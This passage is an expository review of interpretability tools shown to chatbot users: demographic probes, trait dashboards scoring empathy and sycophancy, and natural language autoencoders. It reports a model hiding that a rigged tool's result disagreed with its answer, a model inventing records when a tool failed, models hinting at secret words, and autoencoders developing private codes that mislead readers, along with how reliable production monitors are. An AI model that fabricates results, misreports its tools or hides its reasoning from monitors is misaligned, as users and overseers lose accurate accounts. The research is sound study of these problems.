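The scores of the two averages always differ by exactly 1, but zero isn't necessarily halfway between them. In this example, the empathetic average scores 1.3 and the unempathetic average 0.3. A display that labels every positive score "empathetic" would give that label to the new activation, even though it is much closer to the unempathetic average. With other numbers, a typical empathetic response could score below zero. Karny and colleagues rescale the scores so that the most extreme prompts they tried score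 1 and −1, but they rescale positive and negative scores separately, so zero stays where it was.

### What a chatbot infers about its user

An earlier dashboard, TalkTuner, shows users a chatbot's internal estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect these attributes from the activations of Llama2-Chat-13B. The training data were conversations that language models had written while playing users with known attributes. The dashboard shows the most likely category for each attribute with a percentage. Users can override a category, for example by setting gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again.

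Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit for a party, a trip and an exercise plan. They worked with an ordinary chat window, with the dashboard, and with the dashboard plus its controls. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78% of the time. Across all turns, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

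Participants' own reports don't come from the model, so they are an independent reference for checking the dashboard. But the group was so uniform that the dashboard's 78% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. All 19 participants had a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always showed an adult woman with a college education would have been right at least 82% of the time.

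The dashboard was most useful when the chatbot's internal model of the user was wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. He could tell this was a bad basis for advice without knowing how neural networks work, because he knew his own gender. Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which a reading was wrong about the user but still matched the chatbot's behavior.

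The controls exposed other problems. When one participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day Maldives trip to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they set the user's status to low, it stated there were no direct flights. The two answers contradict each other, so a user who saw both would know that one was wrong without knowing anything about flights.

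The comparison has a technical weakness because the controls and the readings use different probes. A changed answer proves that the chatbot can treat people differently, but not that the displayed reading caused the first answer.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had guessed their attributes. This is reasonable for advice about clothes, which depends on the person, but not for facts, since a chatbot's guess about a user's age can be right while its flight details are wrong. Some participants trusted the chatbot less after discovering stereotyped answers, which seems justified, but participants were not asked to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most were students or researchers, so people in general may find such problems less often.

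### Predicting a chatbot's character from its instructions

Karny and colleagues' 2025 study examined the model's own behavior rather than its picture of the user. Eighty people each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support. They then predicted how it would score on eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic versus unempathetic, sycophantic (flattering or agreeing too readily) versus honest, and hallucinatory versus factual. Next, 42 of them saw the scores that the model, Llama-3.2-3B, produced for their prompt, displayed in a sunburst chart, a ring of wedges that extend further outward for stronger traits. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could then chat with their chatbot for ten minutes and revise the prompt.

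The researchers analyzed the two traits in each pair separately, leaving out "toxic" because no prompt produced a positive score for it. People's predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the remaining 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated, by between 0.7 and 1.2 standard deviations. They expected less sycophancy (by 0.4) and less seriousness (by 1.8). These results overlap, because a person who expects too much honesty will usually expect too little sycophancy.

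Karny and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias, but predictions and scores were positively correlated for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. People could therefore predict fairly well which prompts would score higher, and their predictions differed from the scores mainly in overall level. A misplaced zero on the scale would produce the same pattern. The researchers also suspect that their coarse rating scale made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

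Some of the scores also tracked their traits poorly. The researchers tested them by having another model write prompts that called for a trait at levels from 1 to 5, then checking how well the score followed the level. The level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but 56% or 57% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The finding that people expected too much factual accuracy thus depends on the hallucination score, which was the least reliable.

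After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than people who hadn't, with averages of 5.60 and 5.13 on a 7-point scale (p = .042). They were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behavior, and they didn't revise their prompts more often or create chatbots with different personalities. Karny and colleagues suggest that trust rose because people could see evidence of how their prompt affected the model, which may have made them more comfortable without giving them a sense of control.

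It isn't clear that the chart raised trust. The group that saw it reported somewhat higher trust before the chat too, though not significantly, and the change from before to after didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). An increase would be odd, because the chart generally gave people a less flattering picture of their chatbot than they expected. But the existence of a measurement can reassure people whatever it shows, as the Q-values did in Ehsan and colleagues' robot study.

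One participant described the kind of warning such a display could give. The participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw in the chart that the model wasn't prioritizing them, and reported, "Then the bot presented false information." The study didn't measure how often low honesty scores precede false answers, and a single case can't establish that.

### Following the scores through a conversation

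A score for the system prompt can become outdated once the conversation starts. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, therefore updated the display after every message. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and scored six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The score comes from the activation at the end of the user's message, before the model starts its reply, so it is closer to a forecast of the reply than a measurement of it.

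The 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bolder chatbot that would play characters. Nobody saw scores in the first conversation. In the second, 81 people saw none, 85 saw a static chart for the system prompt, and 80 saw a live chart. The live chart also had a graph of each trait's score over time and drew attention to the trait that had just changed most.

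After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on all six traits from −10 to 10, which the researchers converted to a scale from −1 to 1. They measured each person's error as

> error = square root of the average, over six traits, of (rating − score)²

where the score is the trait's average over the whole conversation. In the second conversation, people who saw either chart had smaller errors than people who saw none, by 0.36 standard deviations (p = .008). People with the live chart had smaller errors than people with the static one, by 0.32 standard deviations (p = .037). The benefit of the charts was concentrated in conversations with the role-playing chatbot.

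By the end of the study, participants in the control group rated their own ability to predict the chatbot an average of 0.41 points higher on a 7-point scale (p = .046), while the groups with charts showed no increase. Karny and colleagues conclude that the charts temper overconfidence. But they report no direct test of whether the change differed between groups, and a p-value just below .05 in one group and above it in the others is weak evidence of a difference. Trust also rose in the control group and not in the others, roughly the opposite of the 2025 result.

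### The display as its own answer key

The larger problem is that the experiment counted participants as accurate if their ratings matched the model's scores, which the live chart showed them. Similarly, people who can see a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high will give estimates closer to its reading than people who can't, but will know less about the real temperature. The experiment would have favored the charts even if the scores had been meaningless, as long as participants took them seriously.

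Karny and colleagues reply that participants weren't copying an answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation by integrating many readings, and no single chart showed the average. The results give this some support. If participants had copied the last chart they saw, the live version should have had an advantage when the researchers compared ratings with the final scores, but it had no significant advantage there. Integrating the readings doesn't make them correct, though. If they are all wrong in the same direction, their average will be wrong in that direction too.

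The reply therefore supports the narrower claim that ordinary people can follow six changing scores during a conversation and remember their approximate values. This finding is useful because people did badly with some of the other displays of model internals. Whether following the scores helped people judge the chatbot depends on whether the scores were accurate.

Karny and colleagues did test the scores, with better results than in 2025. When prompts called for a trait at levels from 1 to 10, the level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores for each of the six traits. Three people rated a sample of these prompts, but not the chatbot's replies, and came within about one point of the intended level on average. The test shows that the score follows explicit instructions to be empathetic, but not that it measures empathy in an ordinary conversation without such instructions.

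In another test, simulated users sent messages meant to bring out each trait. With the assistant, the empathy messages raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while the sycophancy messages raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages failed to make the model sycophantic or the score barely detected it. Either way, the test gives little reason to expect a clear warning when the chatbot starts to flatter someone.

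### Kind replies and a negative score

Participant P224 asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator. P224 saw the live chart but relied on the text, explaining that "I can read how the AI responded", and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score, however, was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. This disagreement made P224 one of the least accurate participants on the study's measure. It would produce an error of 0.56 even with perfect ratings on the other five traits.

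Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies appear supportive, but they present the case as one where the participant ignored useful information about the model's internal state. A model could write kind sentences while its activations indicated something else, and revealing such a mismatch is the best reason to show users internal readings. If the negative score reflects such a mismatch, it should predict something a user could notice later, such as a dismissive reply, but Karny and colleagues do not report testing this.

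A more ordinary explanation is that the prompts defining the unempathetic end of the scale combined dismissing people's emotions with concentrating on facts. A friendly, practical answer about audiobook work concentrates on facts without dismissing emotions. The other cases in the paper fit this explanation. The chatbot's empathy score averaged −0.46 over one participant's questions about politics and retirement savings. For another participant, P146, it fell to −0.65 when the conversation turned to a retirement account. But P146 also found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", so the score sometimes matched a reader's impression of the text.

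Research on a different direction also suggests that scores may largely reflect what the user asked for. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates a model's usual assistant manner from other characters it can play. In three larger models, the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along that direction. If the empathy score works similarly, a drop may mean only that the user has asked for information.

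A negative score also doesn't necessarily indicate the opposite trait. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a direction for altruism in a 7-billion-parameter model and shifted the model's activations along it while the model decided how much of $100 to give away. Shifting them toward altruism raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. Shifting them away from altruism had weak and inconsistent effects, and a strong shift made the model give more in some games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may lie in a different direction. By the same reasoning, a model with a negative empathy score might not be cold.

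The meaning of a direction can reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. They then gave the model a conversation in which a chatbot came to describe itself as a god. Afterward, false answers to questions on that topic scored as more factual than true ones, while general science questions were mostly unaffected. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and small in the 4-billion one. Nobody has checked whether the traits in Karny and colleagues' display reverse in this way, but the risk seems greatest in role play, where their charts appeared to help most.

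### What would settle it

To find out whether the display helped, researchers need a judgment of the chatbot that doesn't come from the scores. The simplest way to get one would be to give transcripts of the conversations to trained raters who can't see the charts. If participants with a chart agreed with these raters more than participants without one did, the chart would have improved their judgment. If the raters found P224's chatbot kind, P224 was right and following the chart would have been a mistake.

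Suitable methods exist for at least two of the traits. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts rate 200 supportive conversations. The experts' median agreement was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and language models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Crowdworkers were less reliable. Some of the questionnaires have separate items for practical advice and for dismissing someone's emotions, which the empathy direction does not distinguish.

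*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy with eight questions, developed using ratings from 877 people. The questions cover uncritical agreement, eagerness to please and excitement, and they distinguished chatbots told to flatter the user from chatbots told to challenge the user. People also tended to rate sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. This complicates a chart that colors empathy green as desirable and sycophancy red as harmful, because the same warm reply may be both empathetic and sycophantic.

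Raters can judge only the text, so they couldn't determine whether a kind-sounding model has a hidden tendency to behave differently. That would have to be checked against the model's later actions. Sun and Zhang found that pushing their model toward forgiveness made it sound more forgiving, but its choices in several games became less forgiving. Researchers could run a similar experiment with users by asking them to predict whether a chatbot will give in when someone insists on a false claim, and then testing the chatbot. If seeing a sycophancy score improved those predictions, the score would provide information that users couldn't get from the text.

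Even this would leave open whether the chatbot's factual answers are right, which neither Neural Transparency study asked participants to judge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which Karny co-authored, 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. They overestimated that chance when they read the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the probability the model gave its answer, for example by sounding unsure when that probability was low.

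That probability is part of the model's output, so reading it doesn't require interpreting the model's activations. It helped because it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which the researchers could check against the correct answers. A sycophancy score might help in the same way if models are wrong more often when they flatter, but a chatbot that agrees too readily will still be right when the user is right.

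## Internal activity translated into sentences

A sycophancy score measures only the trait its designers chose in advance. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a few snippets of English without anyone choosing a trait first, so the snippets can include things nobody thought to measure, such as a rhyme the model is planning. They are much easier to read than an attribution graph, but it is harder to find out whether they are true.

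### From an activation to a text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in an activation h in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a text z of four or five snippets. The reconstructor receives only z and computes an activation ĥ from it. Training adjusts both to reduce

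> reconstruction error = average of |h − ĥ|²

Nobody knows in advance what an activation represents, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. Rebuilding the activation serves as the test instead. The researchers report the result as

> variance explained = 1 − reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives an error of 3, the variance explained is 0.7. The three Claude autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

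This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on passages paired with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of these summaries. Its wording therefore comes partly from another model's guesses about what a language model might be thinking.

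The text is an internal reading, not a path explanation, and covers only the activation at one layer and one word.

### A rhyme and a sum

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They applied the verbalizer at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. All five snippets mentioned a rabbit, and one suggested the ending "Because he was a greedy rabbit". Another quoted a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer that was not in the prompt.

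To test the rabbit plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrot" to "cheese" and so on in the text. The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house". The researchers needed an experiment to show that the rabbit plan influenced what the model wrote, whereas a reader can spot the invented jacket by looking at the prompt.

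In another example, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this account.

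The texts correctly showed that the model had misreported what the tool returned. But a user who learned that the model had ignored the tool would have had good reason to doubt its answer, 491, which was correct. The text for the answer also mentioned deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, because earlier texts didn't mention deception. But a user who read only the text for the answer might conclude that the model was lying about the sum.

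### What reconstruction rewards

A text can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare this to a police lineup. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to identify him, but that doesn't confirm the witness's account of what the suspect did.

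In the main example, a text links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The apologetic words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for bringing ĥ close to h, whether or not the claim is true.

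One objection is that editing these texts can change what a model does. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the text to say that even numbers were penalized, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this ties the activation to the choice but doesn't show that the activation is a "belief" about rewards, since it might equally represent the instructions. That distinction matters little to a user, who mainly needs to know that something other than the request affected the answer. But the evidence came from changing the model, as in the Dallas experiment, and a good reconstruction score alone would not have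 provided it.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives Šekrst and Geld's argument some support. The experiment deleted single claims about the input from the texts. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score is somewhat higher for true claims. However, false claims related to the subject helped more than unrelated ones, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if closeness matters most. Both patterns were noisy, and the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

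Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the reconstruction score can improve while the texts become less useful. They had the small model Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems without writing any steps, and checked whether the verbalizer's text mentioned a plausible solution method. It did so less often later in training than early on, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation gradually displaced details useful to a reader.

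### False claims and attempts to reduce them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims in the texts that could be checked against the input. They found that the texts made false claims at a "substantial" rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Broad claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, a text might get the subject right but name a source the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the texts for several neighboring words were also more likely to be true.

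*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims by changing 1,517 of them, one at a time, in texts from a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The reconstructor may ignore a true claim, so the other 98% were not necessarily false. The 2% is also a lower bound, since the test often misses claims that matter. Still, the result shows that a high overall score provides almost no assurance about any particular detail.

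Dingeto also trained autoencoders on artificial stories in which he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, false wordings that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "mirror" whenever a story contained a lamp, the reconstructor could learn to treat "mirror" as a sign of a lamp. It would then recover the activation correctly, but the text would mislead a human reader every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling the snippets and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so they found little evidence that the reconstructor relied on anything beyond the texts' ordinary meaning.

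Dingeto's remedy, published in July, is to train the model under study itself so that a simple probe can recover chosen facts from its activations. New verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time with the artificial stories, but only 44% to 46% of the time with Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. Without the extra training, the rate for Pythia-160M was nearly zero.

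The probe was more useful than the text. For Pythia, it scored a true claim above a false one in 96% of random pairs, compared with 82% without the extra training. Dingeto then edited texts to contain false claims while keeping their reconstruction scores high. The probe still ranked 95% of pairs correctly, while a probe of the ordinary model fell to 51%, no better than guessing. But someone has to choose the facts before training, so the probe lacks the main advantage of sentences over a fixed set of scores. The facts for Pythia also concerned whether particular words were present, which does little to explain to a user why the model gave an answer.

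In November, Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each text with the passage and several possible continuations, then scored its accuracy from 1 to 9. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, it wrote "likely university setting", where the ordinary verbalizer had wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

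The researchers then added the reward only for 50 final rounds, after 500 rounds of ordinary training. Accuracy on checkable claims improved substantially, while the vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. But the texts became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations.

Opus was instructed that claims about the model's inner state, which matter most here, should "earn nothing and cost nothing", because it had no way to check them. The reward therefore improves the statements that a reader could already check against the conversation. It may also make the other statements more convincing without making them more accurate, since people tend to trust a source that has been right about everything they could check.

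### Hints, fabrications and secrets

Two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests cover something close to what a user needs to know about an answer. The first checks whether a misleading hint caused an error. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. To check whether the square had caused a wrong answer, they asked the last question again without the square. They collected 438 cases in which Qwen then answered correctly and 438 in which it gave the same wrong answer as before.

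Claude Opus 4.8 read the verbalizer's text for the last square, along with 48 labeled examples, and estimated the chance that the hint had caused the error. Its estimates got much better over the first 100 rounds of the verbalizer's training and then stopped improving. Giving the verbalizer activations from more layers and earlier words didn't help, and neither did the reward for true claims. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of interpreting activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than reading the transcript alone.

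Every answer in this test was wrong, so the test measures how well readers can diagnose errors, not whether they can detect them. Knowing that an answer came from a hint could still help a user, as in the cosine problem, but only if the texts reveal this better than the visible conversation does.

The other test was whether the verbalizer's text reveals that a model has made something up. The researchers wrote 62 office tasks, such as looking up a license, that were impossible because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the tasks in which Qwen reliably invented the missing information and didn't admit it. The verbalizer's texts for the invented part sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". Opus again read the texts and scored each from 0 to 10 for signs of fabrication, and a score of 7 or more counted as a warning.

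This is much closer to an ordinary user's position, because the user sees a plausible answer and doesn't know that the tool failed. Only about 1% of texts from conversations without a fabrication triggered a warning, so even a weak detector would be useful. If 10% of the texts about invented information triggered a warning, each warning would multiply the odds of a fabrication by about 10, although the absence of one would barely lower them. However, the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the method. They also knew which words to examine and told Opus what to look for.

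The fabrication test also has an independent record to check the explanations against, because the researchers knew that the tool had failed. Šekrst and Geld point out that no such record exists for a production model's hidden aims or its suspicion that it is being tested. Developers who use these texts to look for either can't easily find out how often the texts are wrong.

The texts contain information from inside the model. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. When the prompts were identical and did not contain the word, the verbalizer's texts named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Guessing from the prompt alone would not have produced this difference.

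But information from inside a model may add little for users who can interpret the visible text well. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to judge the age or native language of a text's author, or when the text was written. Qwen usually did better with the verbalizer's texts about its own activations than with the original writing. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when it read only the writing.

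Language models did nearly all the reading in these experiments, and no ordinary users took part. Opus judged the hints and fabrications, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged most of the texts in Torrielli and colleagues' study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had two of their co-authors grade 186 texts for signs that Claude suspected a test, and the automatic grader agreed with them 97% of the time. This shows that people and models can agree on what a text means, but not that either can use it to judge an answer.

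Users would also have a lot to read. The public verbalizers that Torrielli and colleagues used write about 130 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each position in a conversation, so a 500-token reply would come with about 65,000 tokens of commentary. On three of the four datasets, between 1% and 30% of the texts were relevant to the problem the researchers were looking for. They could find most of the relevant cases from 5% of positions, but they had trained their selection method on examples of the problem.

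### Training a model to report on itself

Besides training a verbalizer on activations, researchers can train the model under study to explain its own behavior, using its actual behavior to determine the correct explanations. Earlier work trained models to describe their own internal features, but such a model may only learn to repeat facts about the version that supplied the training examples. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's reports still match its behavior after that behavior changes.

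They asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained the model to predict how removing the hint would affect its answer. The training examples always described the original model, but training also changed the model's behavior slightly. For instance, the original might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answered B both times. A model that had only memorized the training examples would still predict that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B.

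The trained model's reports usually matched its new behavior rather than its old behavior. The following percentages cover only cases where the two called for different reports and the model's report matched one of them, so they are not overall accuracy rates. The report matched the new behavior in 79% of cases involving hints, 82% of cases testing whether the model judged a story more favorably if the user told it in the first person, and 63% of cases testing whether the user's stated role affected a refusal. An even split would give 50%, so the result for refusals is modest.

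This worked only when Guo and colleagues also penalized large changes in the model's ordinary behavior during training. Without the penalty, the reports matched the old behavior better than the new. They also copied activations from one prompt to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the report. The two effects correlated at 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it, which suggests that the reports had come to depend on much of the same internal activity as the answers. When further training on other material changed a model's behavior again, its reports changed too, even though the researchers had not updated the examples.

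One of Šekrst and Geld's conditions is that a check should be able to prove an explanation wrong, and these reports come closer to meeting it than a verbalizer's text does. Removing the hint shows whether the report was true, and the training examples came from this kind of test. But the reports are much narrower, because they cover the effect of one part of the input and none of the steps between the input and the answer. They also don't settle whether the answer is right, since some hints are correct.

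### What a reader could check

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, the first author of the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, wrote that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. He wrote that such tools are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

A monitor can be useful even if many of its sentences are false, provided that someone investigates its alarms. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, describes an experiment of this kind. An investigator model had to find out why another model behaved oddly. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the verbalizer's texts and less than 3% of the time without them. The investigator could question the other model, compare many texts and discard bad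 leads, which a user with one answer and one paragraph of explanation mostly can't do.

The same announcement promises to turn "Claude's thoughts into text" and warns that the texts can be wrong. Šekrst and Geld expect most people to remember the promise. Their concern is reasonable because people in Palod and colleagues' experiment readily accepted a fluent explanation from a model that had no access to how the answer was produced. A verbalizer's text draws on the model's activations, so its false sentences could be more persuasive than an ordinary justification.

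The raw texts might be less persuasive than this suggests. They are lists of fragments, often about which word should come next, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing got worse during training. A public product, though, would probably have another model tidy them up. This would make them easier to read but remove the repetitions and contradictions that help a careful reader judge them.

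A user can check any statement a verbalizer makes about the conversation against the conversation itself. If the explanation mentions a white jacket that appears nowhere in the conversation, the user has found a false claim and should trust the rest less. Finding no such mistake is weaker evidence that the explanation is accurate, because a verbalizer can describe the subject correctly and still be wrong about what the model was doing with it.

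Šekrst and Geld propose showing these two kinds of statement separately and labeling claims about the model's purposes as hypotheses until someone has tested them by changing the model. They would also show users how often the checkable claims are false and treat that as the minimum error rate for the others. This would be more honest than a single fluent paragraph, but users still couldn't tell from an average error rate which sentence to doubt. A warning such as "the model is inventing this record" would need its own error rate.

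Users can test some claims directly, without special tools. If the text suggests that the model is repeating the user's own guess, the user can ask the question again in a new conversation, leaving out the guess. If the text suggests that the model made up a license record, the user can look up the license.
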